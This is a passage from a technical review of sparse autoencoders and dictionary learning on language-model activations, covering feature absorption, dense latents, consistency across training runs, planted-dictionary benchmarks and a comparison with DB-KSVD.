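where $\hat y_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $f_{1:m}$ contains their activations. In the standard version, all the weights $\beta_m$ are 1. (DB-KSVD has a Matryoshka version too.)

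In the worked example, suppose the inner group contains only the parent's latent. If this latent is inactive on $p+c$, the inner group's squared error on that input is 2 instead of 1. Absorption therefore raises the average squared error by 0.5, but for $\lambda=0.1$ it lowers the total L1 penalty over both groups by only about 0.08. The true dictionary now has a lower loss than the absorbing one.

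It still isn't the best solution, because the inner group is a very narrow autoencoder and can lower its error by hedging. Tilting the parent's atom 32 degrees towards the child reduces the inner group's error from 0.5 to 0.19. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend giving the inner groups less weight, so that hedging and absorption partly cancel. In a synthetic test with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect dictionary.

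They also tested this on Gemma-2-2B with groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, training ten autoencoders for each setting. The best compromise was to give each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest group had a weight of about 0.32. Compared with both the standard Matryoshka version and an ordinary autoencoder, this improved the detection of known concepts, the measure of feature splitting and the results of one of two tests that remove a concept by switching off latents. Absorption remained low. Results on the other removal test were better with higher weights on the inner groups, which they could not explain.

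Matryoshka training helps little when the features have no hierarchy. On the benchmark of Tang and colleagues, where all features are independent, it recovered 83.7% of them, compared with 84.9% for TopK. Tang and colleagues also propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty to the objective that pulls some latents towards directions the experimenter already knows. Given 100 of the 1,000 true directions, a TopK autoencoder with anchoring recovered 87.6% of the other 900. This gain is small and requires information that is rarely available in practice. The benchmark also doesn't test absorption.

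Another approach is to penalise atoms that point in similar directions, as the autoencoder variant OrtSAE (2025) does. In the worked example, the true atoms are orthogonal, while the absorbing ones have an inner product of 0.71. Suppose the penalty is $\eta$ times the squared inner product. A small amount of absorption $\delta$ then adds about $\eta\delta^2$ to the loss through the penalty and lowers the rest of the loss by about $\lambda\delta/2$. For small enough $\delta$, the decrease is larger than the increase, so the penalty reduces absorption without eliminating it. With $\eta=\lambda$, the best solution has an inner product of about 0.21.

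Pali and Schnass considered a similar penalty for classical dictionary learning but decided against it because it would take a lot of computation and because penalties tend to complicate the loss landscape and slow convergence. They instead replaced atoms to remove duplicates, which result from a failed search. Replacement might not fix absorption, because the new atom could become a mixture again, whereas a penalty changes which dictionary has the lowest loss.

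Both methods assume that the true atoms are far apart. If a parent and child in a language model have similar true directions, a penalty would push the learned atoms away from the true ones. A threshold can also miss absorption. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, far below the thresholds of 0.5 to 0.9 that Pali and Schnass used. A penalty acts on such small overlaps, but only weakly, since the square of 0.12 is about 0.014.

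## Dense latents: collapsed units or real directions

While absorption makes a general latent fire too rarely, other latents fire on a large share of tokens, which seems to defeat the purpose of a sparse autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same threshold in a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind. For comparison, with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, the average latent fires on only 0.4% of tokens.

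Dense latents are few but make up many of the latents active on an average token. Figures from Sun and colleagues imply that a little over 100 of the 16,384 latents in one Gemma Scope autoencoder were dense. Since each dense latent fires on at least a tenth of all tokens, an average of at least ten are active per token.

Researchers suspected that training produced dense latents by accident, because the texts that activate them often have nothing obvious in common. The usual sparsity penalties also do little to prevent them. If latent $i$ fires on a share $\omega_i$ of tokens, a penalty on the number of active latents averages to $\lambda\sum_i\omega_i$. Smith and colleagues point out that this depends only on the total. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 50 latents that each fire on 1%. TopK fixes the same total at $k$, so it doesn't discourage dense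 latents either.

### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Sun and colleagues studied the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, which use JumpReLU, and trained TopK autoencoders of their own on Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. In all of them, dense latents tended to come in opposite pairs. The measure of this was

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\ \cos(w_i,w_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j),$$

where $w$ stands for encoder vectors and $d$ for atoms. The score is close to 1 if some other latent has both vectors nearly reversed. (Two copies of the same latent would also score close to 1, but the high scores all came from opposite pairs.) Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

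The pairs make sense because a latent's output cannot be negative. Suppose the activations vary along a direction $v$ by an amount $a$ that is positive on half the tokens and negative on the rest. One latent can output $\max(a,0)$ with the atom $v$, and another $\max(-a,0)$ with the atom $-v$. Together they reproduce $av$, and each fires on half the tokens. K-SVD would need only one atom, since its coefficients can be negative.

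This is evidence that the dense latents represent something that varies, because a constant offset has the same sign on every token and would need only one latent. But the mean may still play a part. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that dense latents are unusually similar to the autoencoder's bias vector, and Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents that align with the decoder bias. Perhaps the bias sets a typical value along a direction and the pair represents deviations above and below it.

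### Removing the dense directions

The most direct test was to remove the dense directions and train again. Sun and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on 1 billion tokens of activations from layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. They then deleted the part of each activation vector in the subspace spanned by the dense latents, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They did this with 16,384 and with 32,768 latents.

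If training makes some latents dense regardless of the data, new ones should appear in other directions. If density depends on particular directions in the activations, few should appear. The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control.

This is strong evidence that dense latents don't come from a fault in the objective or the optimiser alone, but it doesn't show that the language model uses the deleted directions. Latents that only reproduce a large mean would give the same result, because deleting their subspace also deletes most of the mean. The control doesn't rule this out, since it matches the number of deleted directions but probably not how much of the activations they account for. A stricter experiment would centre the data first and use control directions with as much variance as the dense ones.

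The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps and stayed stable, so too little training is not their cause. Poor initialization could still produce the same curve.

### What the dense latents represent

Better evidence that some dense latents are meaningful comes from what they do. Sun and colleagues sorted them into six kinds with automatic tests:

| Kind | Signal | Test |
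|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context-binding | The current topic within one text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the right way |
| Nullspace | Directions that hardly affect the predicted token directly | Over 20% of the encoder vector's norm lies in the ten weakest output directions |
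| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share it |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Some of these signals are plausibly present on every token. For instance, predicting a full stop requires tracking how far into the sentence the current token is.

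The activation of one pair of nullspace latents closely follows the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. Deleting this pair's direction lowered the entropy. Freezing the scaling factor in the model's normalisation step made this effect much smaller, which suggests that the direction adjusts the model's confidence through normalisation.

Context-binding latents may explain why dense latents look meaningless in a random sample of texts. One pair of latents separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a second language model which latent's activating examples each continuation resembled. For the most successful pairs, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80%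 when they came from other texts. The direction seems to mark whichever topic is current, although a general property that is hard to name could produce similar results.

These tests explain less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even when dense signals are real, each may not have its own latent. If two signals are present on every token, any two independent directions in their plane reproduce both with the same number of active latents, so sparsity does not favor the signals' own directions. This would explain why, in the workshop paper, different random seeds gave the same dense subspace but different dense latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for unstable latents in general.

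### When latents fire on everything

In other cases, latents are dense because of how the autoencoder is initialised. A large mean in the data keeps some latents always on and others dead, and centring the data prevents both. Random encoder vectors are as likely to point towards the mean as away from it, so Simon and colleagues' formula for the share of latents that start below zero on every input also gives the share that start above zero on every input. For ReLU at $\gamma=20$, both shares are 42%, and only about a sixth of the latents respond to differences between inputs.

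MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, give a possible example from outside language. They trained autoencoders on the internal activations of GraphCast, which forecasts global weather. In preliminary runs with an L1 penalty, a small set of latents fired on every example and most of the dictionary was underused. They describe this as a problem of "dead" features, although the latents in that small set are always active. They had more success with TopK and an auxiliary loss like AuxK, but some of their sparser autoencoders still never used all their latents. Either a large mean or a poorly tuned penalty would produce the pattern in the preliminary runs, and those runs do not distinguish the two.

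### Penalising frequent firing

If dense latents are undesirable, one can make frequent firing more expensive. Smith and colleagues replaced the usual penalty for JumpReLU autoencoders with

$$\lambda\sum_i\omega_i\Big(1+\frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\Big),$$

where $\omega_0$ is the frequency at which the additional term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With $\omega_0=0.1$, a latent that fires on half of all tokens costs 3 units instead of 0.5. Fifty latents that each fire on 1% cost 0.55 units together instead of 0.5, so rare latents are hardly affected.

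Smith and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with $\omega_0$ set to 0.1 or 0.01. The penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged, especially at 0.1. At the same number of active latents, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared favourably with TopK and with Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

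The new penalty tended to score better on interpretability than the standard one when latents were weighted by how often they fire, but there was no clear pattern when all latents were weighted equally. The frequency-weighted average is more informative here because a hundred uninterpretable dense latents hardly change the unweighted mean over 131,000 latents, even though they fire on almost every token.

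Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a better score may not mean a better dictionary. Dense latents may represent real directions that nobody has yet interpreted, and the penalty may only split each of them into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. The formula rewards such splitting. Ten latents with nearly the same atom, each firing on a different 5% of tokens, could replace the single latent above and reduce the total penalty from 3 units to 0.75. The dense latent would disappear from a frequency histogram, but the dictionary would contain ten near-duplicates in its place.

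Sun and colleagues see their findings as an argument against penalties of this kind. That seems right for directions with a demonstrated function, such as the pair that adjusts the model's confidence. Most dense latents remain unexplained, and for these neither side has shown whether the penalty removes noise or information. It would help settle this to check whether a penalised autoencoder's extra error lies mostly in the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an unpenalised one.

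### A fixed atom for the common component

Classical dictionary learning avoids much of this problem by handling the common component separately from the sparse coefficients. In a small image patch, that component is the average brightness. If the pixels of a patch average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the constant part has 100 times the squared length of the variation. Without the separation, matching pursuit would choose its first atom almost entirely by how well it fits the brightness.

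The fixed constant atom in K-SVD's dictionary for faces prevents this. Aharon and colleagues note that earlier sparse coding researchers took the same precaution.

The fixed atom has a separate coefficient for each patch, so it can represent differences in brightness between patches. Centring cannot, because it subtracts the same vector from every input. The atom is dense by design, and because its coefficient can be positive or negative, it serves the same function as a pair of latents with opposite directions.

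Language models have a comparable component that centring doesn't remove. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction in the middle layers of ten models still accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance after they subtracted the mean, because a few tokens have enormous values in a few dimensions. TopK autoencoders usually spread this direction over many latents. If $v$ is the dominant direction and $u$ is at right angles to it, the atoms $(v+u)/\sqrt2$ and $(v-u)/\sqrt2$ with equal coefficients add up to a multiple of $v$. An L1 penalty would favour a single atom along $v$, because its coefficient is 0.71 times the sum of the other two. TopK doesn't favour either option as long as there are free places among the $k$ active latents.

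Each dictionary contained 38 to 106 latents that shared the direction in this way. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with enormous values had atoms at least slightly aligned with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, such latents fired almost only at the start of a text. A dominant component can therefore take up some of a token's limited active latents without any latent crossing the 10% threshold for dense latents.

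Delisle and Tan propose a remedy that closely resembles the fixed atom. They remove the dominant direction from each activation vector, train the autoencoder on the rest and add the removed part back to the output. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models. Part of the gain comes from having one more coefficient. With 63 latents plus the separate coefficient, Qwen-2.5-7B kept almost all of its improvement, and three other models kept 68% to 80% of theirs.

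A good starting point alone was not enough. When Delisle and Tan started one latent of a GPT-2 autoencoder along the dominant direction and then trained it normally, the median number of latents sharing that direction fell from 65 to one, but the unexplained share of the remaining variance rose from 0.149 to 0.165.

### Telling the two kinds apart

Centring takes the least work of the three tests and should come first, because a large mean can look like a real dense signal in the other two. The table lists the results expected from three possible causes.

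| Cause of density | After centring | After deleting the dense subspace and retraining | With a new random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large constant mean | Disappears | Does not return | Same direction |
| Signal that varies and is present on most tokens | Remains | Does not return | Same subspace, perhaps different latents |
| Objective or optimiser alone | Remains | Returns in other directions | Different subspace |

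Dense latents that return after the deletion are thus the suspicious ones. To compare seeds, one should measure the angles between whole subspaces, since matching latents one by one could make a stable signal look like noise.

Agreement between layers is weaker evidence that dense latents are real directions. Sun and colleagues found that layers 10 to 22 of Gemma-2-2B have largely the same dense subspace, while random sets of other latents barely overlap between layers. But each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so a large mean activation could also persist from layer to layer and produce this overlap.

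A latent in the second row of the table represents something real in the activations, but the language model may not use it. Testing this requires changing the activations along the latent's direction and checking whether the model's output changes in a specific way, as it did for the pair that tracks entropy.

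## Repeated runs and planted dictionaries as tests

Nobody knows the lowest loss that a dictionary of a given size could reach on a language model's activations, so it is impossible to tell from one training run whether it ended in a poor local optimum. A second run from another random start gives some evidence, because if there is a single best dictionary and both runs found it, their dictionaries must match. Planted data, which are generated from a known dictionary, give stronger evidence because the experimenter can also compute the loss of that dictionary.

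### Matching latents between two runs

Two autoencoders can contain the same latents in a different order, so the latents have to be paired before they are compared. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A in one run has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latents X and Y in the other run, and latent B has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Pairing A with its closest match, X, leaves B with Y, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.6.

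Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents of one autoencoder with those of the other twice, first by encoder vectors and then by atoms. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the share was 30%. Larger dictionaries and larger values of $k$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

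Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain an atom whose cosine similarity to the latent's own atom is 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% do. They also compared several types of autoencoder, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single dictionary for several values of $k$ at once.

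| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

At about 60 active latents, the types of sparse autoencoder whose runs agree least also reconstruct best. If disagreement mainly reflected bad optima, one would expect the opposite, although the L1 penalty also reduces the ReLU version's accuracy somewhat by shrinking its coefficients.

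Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rank the autoencoder types in the opposite order. They measure the average absolute cosine similarity over all matched pairs of atoms, which cannot be compared directly with a share of latents. On Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, TopK scored about 0.80, and both TopK and BatchTopK scored higher than ReLU. They take this as evidence that high consistency is attainable.

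Latents that rarely fire may explain part of the conflict. Song and colleagues found more of them in the ReLU autoencoder, and they matched poorly. A dead latent's atom stays close to its random starting direction, so it won't resemble any atom in the other run. If 80% of latents match at 0.95 and the other 20% are dead and match at 0.1, the mean is only 0.78, even though the live latents agree closely. Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary loss to discourage dead latents, which would remove much of this effect. The two groups also used different models, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type of autoencoder the highest consistency.

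Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect TopK runs to agree. A theorem from classical dictionary learning guarantees a unique dictionary, up to order and scale, if two conditions hold. Different codes with $k$ non-zeros must give different signals, and the data must include a suitable set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ signals. For $m=16$ atoms and $k=3$, that is 940,800 signals, far more than the 50,000 in their small experiment. For 16,384 atoms and $k=64$, it is more than $10^{360}$. Uniqueness may hold with much less data, but this theorem does not explain the agreement they measured.

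### Why good runs might disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convex loss and its many local optima. Other explanations fit at least as well. For example, the language model may have many more features than the autoencoder has latents, so each run learns a different selection.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of the latents in one run were absent from the other eight. If all features were equally likely to be selected, an overlap of 42% would give each latent a 58% chance of being absent from any other run, and only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be absent from all eight. Unequal chances fit much better. If 38% of latents appear in every run, and each of the rest has a 7% chance of appearing in any given run, the expected overlap is about 42% and about 35% of latents are absent from the other eight runs.

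Rare features are likely candidates for the second group. In the TopK autoencoders of Song and colleagues, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent latents. Paulo and Belrose found that some unshared latents had clear, accurate explanations, so a latent that appears in only one run is not necessarily noise.

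As with dense latents, different runs can learn the same subspace but different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 planted atoms in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the atoms in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 atoms in nearly every run, while atoms from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So this mechanism is enough to make runs differ. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs also spanned similar subspaces, but the experiment doesn't show that this mechanism causes all the differences there.

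Spare latents have a similar effect. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on data from 80 true atoms. Similarity to the true dictionary was 0.95, but similarity between runs was only 0.77. The first figure covers only the 80 latents that best match the true atoms, while the second also includes the 80 left without a true atom to match. With too few latents (80 for 800 true atoms), similarity was 0.75 to the true dictionary and 0.60 between runs.

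Finally, a run may be unfinished. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents were shared with the reference after 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million, by Paulo and Belrose's definition. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 25 million, so a loss curve that looks flat is poor evidence that the atoms have stopped changing. More training doesn't remove all the disagreement, however. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

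Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such runs converge to the same latents if they share an objective, each has enough data, the optimiser approaches the best solution, and that solution is unique up to the order of the latents. If the runs disagree, at least one of these conditions failed, but the optimiser may still have come close to the best solution.

Agreement between runs can also mislead. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index in both autoencoders, which is very unlikely unless the runs had the same starting weights. If they did, the shares above are probably too high for runs with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose report that the Gemma Scope autoencoders all started from one seed, so similarities between their layers need the same caution. Even independent runs can agree on a wrong dictionary, because if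 the loss falls steadily from the true atoms towards absorption, every run will end up with absorption.

### Comparing the losses of the runs

If one run ends at a clearly higher loss than another with the same settings, it did not reach the best solution, whatever its atoms look like. Nearly equal losses are harder to interpret, because many small failures average out in a large dictionary. Suppose 4,096 latents each have an independent 10% chance of going wrong. Each run would then have about 410 bad latents, give or take 19, so the losses would be almost the same even though no run is close to the best solution. A search can also fail by the same amount repeatedly, as in the classical runs described earlier, where six of ten random starts each missed four of 48 atoms.

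Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the unstable latents matter. They switched off random groups of stable latents, and groups of unstable latents four times as large to compensate for their lower firing rate. Explained variance fell only slightly without the unstable latents, but much more without the stable ones. Different choices of unstable latents could therefore give nearly the same loss. This fits a landscape with many almost equally good dictionaries better than one in which most runs end far above the optimum, but it can't rule out that every run lacks the same valuable atoms.

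Good explanations of individual latents aren't enough to validate a dictionary either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, few latents were stable, yet automatically written explanations could still score highly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds together with the shares of dead and duplicate latents, and treating a dictionary as one valid decomposition among several.

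### A planted dictionary with 16,384 atoms

With planted data, researchers know what the autoencoder should find, but early tests were tiny. In the experiment with 16 true atoms in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues measured a similarity to the true atoms of 0.97 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.63 for a ReLU autoencoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 true atoms in 768 dimensions.

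Their generator first samples which features fire in each data point. Firing is partly correlated across features, and the probabilities range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together. The generator then draws a strength for each active feature, adds up the corresponding atoms and adds a constant offset. On average 34 features are active at once, and a typical atom has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

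Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents and between 15 and 45 active latents per input. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed inputs poorly, but they matched the true atoms best and their latents detected the true features best, with an average F1 score of up to 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally. Autoencoders that use matching pursuit instead of an encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but recovered the true atoms poorly.

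Linear classifiers trained with the true labels reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the encoder's simple form does not seem to be what limits the autoencoders. The search or the objective may instead be preventing them from finding equally good detectors.

The benchmark's autoencoders have only a quarter as many latents as there are true atoms. With so few latents, mixing correlated features usually gives the lowest squared error, so imperfect recovery alone is not evidence of a bad optimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the small size on purpose, because autoencoders for language models are probably too narrow as well, and they regard clean recovery under these conditions as the goal.

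The matching pursuit results suggest that the problem lies in the objective. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same atoms into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the matching pursuit autoencoders explained more of the variance but recovered the true atoms less well. The more flexible coding step apparently used accidental overlaps between atoms to reduce the error. To confirm that the wrong atoms score better on the objective than the true ones, one would also need the error of the true atoms under the same coding step.

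The evidence of a failed search is better when few latents are active. With 15 active latents per input, BatchTopK autoencoders had many latents that almost never fired, and Matryoshka autoencoders had even more, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that training settles into poor local minima.

Rare features can't explain these latents, because even the rarest true feature should fire about 500 times in the million samples used to check for dead latents. The best dictionary shouldn't waste any latents either, since at least 12,288 true atoms have no latent of their own. Pointing a wasted latent at one of these atoms would reduce the error on some inputs, so a lower loss must exist. "Local minimum" may still be the wrong term. As with other dead latents, the loss could be flat in the parameters of a latent that hardly ever fires, leaving no gradient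 for training to follow.

An experiment with a modified auxiliary loss supports this reading. The usual loss trains all dead latents on the error of the full Matryoshka autoencoder, but the early groups have much larger errors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each group's dead latents on that group's error, fewer latents were dead, though some remained, and the autoencoder improved, most of all at low sparsity levels.

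### Near-zero loss without recovery

Other planted tests give the autoencoder more latents than there are true features. One is the Linear Representation Bench of Tang and colleagues, which has 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions and uses 16,000 latents. A feature counts as recovered if the similarity between its direction and some encoder vector is above 0.95. TopK and BatchTopK both recovered about 85% of the features. Feature anchoring helped BatchTopK most, raising its recovery to 89.4%.

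ReLU and JumpReLU recovered none, with or without anchoring. The average best similarity was 0.205 for ReLU and 0.237 for JumpReLU. Since 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.15, training had hardly brought the encoder vectors closer to the true directions. The atoms may have been somewhat closer, since the benchmark scores only the encoder vectors.

A bad optimum isn't needed to explain such a failure. A ReLU autoencoder with enough latents can reproduce every input without learning any features, because

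$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)=a.$$

Any 768 directions at right angles to one another are enough to reconstruct all inputs perfectly, if each direction has one latent pointing along it and another pointing the opposite way. These 1,536 latents make up less than a tenth of the dictionary. This solution uses about 768 latents per input when about ten would be enough, so only a strong enough sparsity penalty makes it worse than the true one.

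Tang and colleagues also blame insufficient sparsity, and their four-feature example likewise shows that loss can be near zero without the features being recovered. TopK directly limits the number of active latents, and it recovered more features when this limit was closer to the true number of about ten.

The ReLU figures need some caution because another table in the same paper reports 85.5% recovery with anchoring for the same number of features, not zero. That table's own results also can't all come from a single recovery threshold. It reports that none of 800 features were recovered at an average best similarity of 0.361, but 98.9% of 900 were recovered at a lower average of 0.345.

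Anchoring had a much larger effect on real image embeddings, where Tang and colleagues used the average embedding of each image class as a stand-in for a true feature. With 30 anchors, TopK's recovery rose from 0% to 24% and its average best similarity from 0.52 to 0.85. But the averages of different classes may resemble one another, so an anchored latent could score well on many classes it was not anchored to. Matching the test classes against the anchors alone would show how much of the gain comes from this resemblance.

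### Starting from the true dictionary

Planted data allow a more direct test, in which one autoencoder starts training from random weights and another from the true atoms. Both use the same objective, and researchers can then compare their final losses and atoms.

| Final loss from the true atoms | What happens to the true atoms | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than from random weights | They stay in place | The search from random weights failed |
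| About the same | They drift away as the loss falls | The objective prefers another dictionary |
| Lower than from random weights | They drift away as the loss falls | Both problems are present |
| About the same | They stay in place | Several dictionaries are equally good |

Two small examples from earlier sections fail for different reasons. With signals along two directions 60 degrees apart, training can get stuck at a positive error even though starting from the true atoms gives zero error, so the problem is the search. In the absorption example, training from the true atoms lowers the loss by moving the child's atom towards the parent, so the problem is the objective.

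The test needs some care with autoencoders, because the planted dictionary supplies the atoms but not the encoder. If the encoder starts out random, its wrong codes will move the atoms away from their true values in the first few steps, and the drift will look as though the objective had a better optimum elsewhere. It would be safer to hold the atoms fixed until the encoder has adapted, and then train them with a small learning rate. A high rate could move training away from a good solution that it would otherwise have kept.

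For ITKrM, theory and experiments together come close to this test. Estimates that start near the true atoms move closer to them, while random starts miss about 1% of the atoms, so those atoms are missing because the search failed to find them. No published study seems to have run the full comparison on a sparse autoencoder with a large planted dictionary.

The closest comparable experiment on a language model is by Gerasimov and colleagues, who started training from atoms that many runs had in common. They pooled the atoms of several GPT-2 autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After training on only about 2 million tokens, the new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. With the same amount of training, starting from the atoms that reappeared least often gave a worse result than starting from random weights.

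If single runs usually stopped far short of the best dictionary, combining what they found might have produced a better dictionary than any of them, but it did not. This is only weak evidence against a failed search, because the atoms that most runs find are not necessarily the true ones, and 2 million tokens is little compared with the billion used for the original runs. Training also moved some of the chosen atoms towards directions that other runs rarely find, so the objective apparently did not always favour the common atoms.

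The full test would take about three hours on SynthSAEBench using a single H100 graphics processor. It would involve training ten autoencoders, five starting from random weights and five from the 4,096 most common true atoms, at 15 to 20 minutes each.

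## K-SVD and sparse autoencoders on the same data

Another way to check whether a sparse autoencoder's training stopped at a poor solution is to train a second dictionary on the same activations with a completely different optimiser. If the second dictionary is clearly better, the autoencoder did not find the best one. For a long time, K-SVD was too slow for this comparison. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* that methods like K-SVD do not scale to large language models and may not be faithful to the models' internals. Valentin and colleagues solved the scaling problem with Double-Batch K-SVD (DB-KSVD).

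### Making K-SVD fast enough

Earlier implementations of K-SVD had handled hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of signals. Valentin and colleagues used 2.6 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, each with 2,304 dimensions.

Much of the saving comes from the coding step. Plain matching pursuit compares the residual with every atom at every step, which takes about 9.4 million multiplications for 4,096 atoms. But once the method has subtracted an atom's contribution, the new inner products follow from the old ones:

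$$D^\top r\leftarrow D^\top r-\langle r,d_j\rangle\,D^\top d_j.$$

DB-KSVD computes $D^\top D$ once per coding pass and looks up the column it needs, so each step takes only 4,096 multiplications. It compares each signal with the full dictionary once instead of $k$ times.

The atom updates were harder to speed up. Aharon and colleagues found that updating all atoms at once from old values gives worse dictionaries. Updating them one at a time, however, leaves most of a large computer idle. DB-KSVD updates 128 atoms at a time, in shuffled order, and shares the results before starting the next 128. For each atom, it computes only the leading singular vector instead of the full decomposition.

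Each iteration uses a new batch of 65,536 activations. With 4,096 atoms and $k=20$, a run of 40 iterations takes about 8 minutes. Valentin and colleagues estimate from a smaller problem that ordinary K-SVD would need over 30 days. At $k=80$, however, a batch takes 338 seconds instead of 5.5, so 40 iterations would take almost four hours.

Small batches are a problem for rare features because DB-KSVD, as described, refits each atom to the current batch alone, whereas online dictionary learning keeps running sums over past signals. With 16,384 atoms and $k=20$, the average atom has 80 signals per batch to fit. If only one signal in the batch uses an atom, the update makes that atom a copy of the part of the signal that the other atoms don't explain.

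Valentin and colleagues stopped at 2.6 million activations because the error for both dictionary sizes had flattened after about 1.3 million. They also cite a theoretical lower bound on the number of samples that grows with the square of the number of atoms, so a dictionary four times as large would need 16 times as many samples. The atoms may therefore still have been changing after the error stopped falling, as Ghosh and colleagues saw in autoencoders.

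### Six scores on language-model activations

Valentin and colleagues compared their dictionaries with existing autoencoders on six metrics from SAEBench, a standard benchmark:

- *Loss recovered*: how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.
- *Autointerpretability*: whether a language model can explain a latent well enough to predict where it fires.
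- *Absorption*: how often specific latents take over from a general one.
- *Sparse probing*: how well a few latents identify a known concept.
- *Spurious correlation removal*: whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier.
- *Attribute-value entanglement*: whether one can change one attribute of a thing, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes.

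With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the ReLU autoencoder on everything except autointerpretability and one of the sparse probing results. It was also generally competitive with newer autoencoders, including TopK and Matryoshka, again except on autointerpretability. With 16,384 atoms, the results were similar, but DB-KSVD had much less absorption than almost all the autoencoders. Results on the smaller model Pythia-160M followed the same trends, though there was no autoencoder baseline for attribute-value entanglement.

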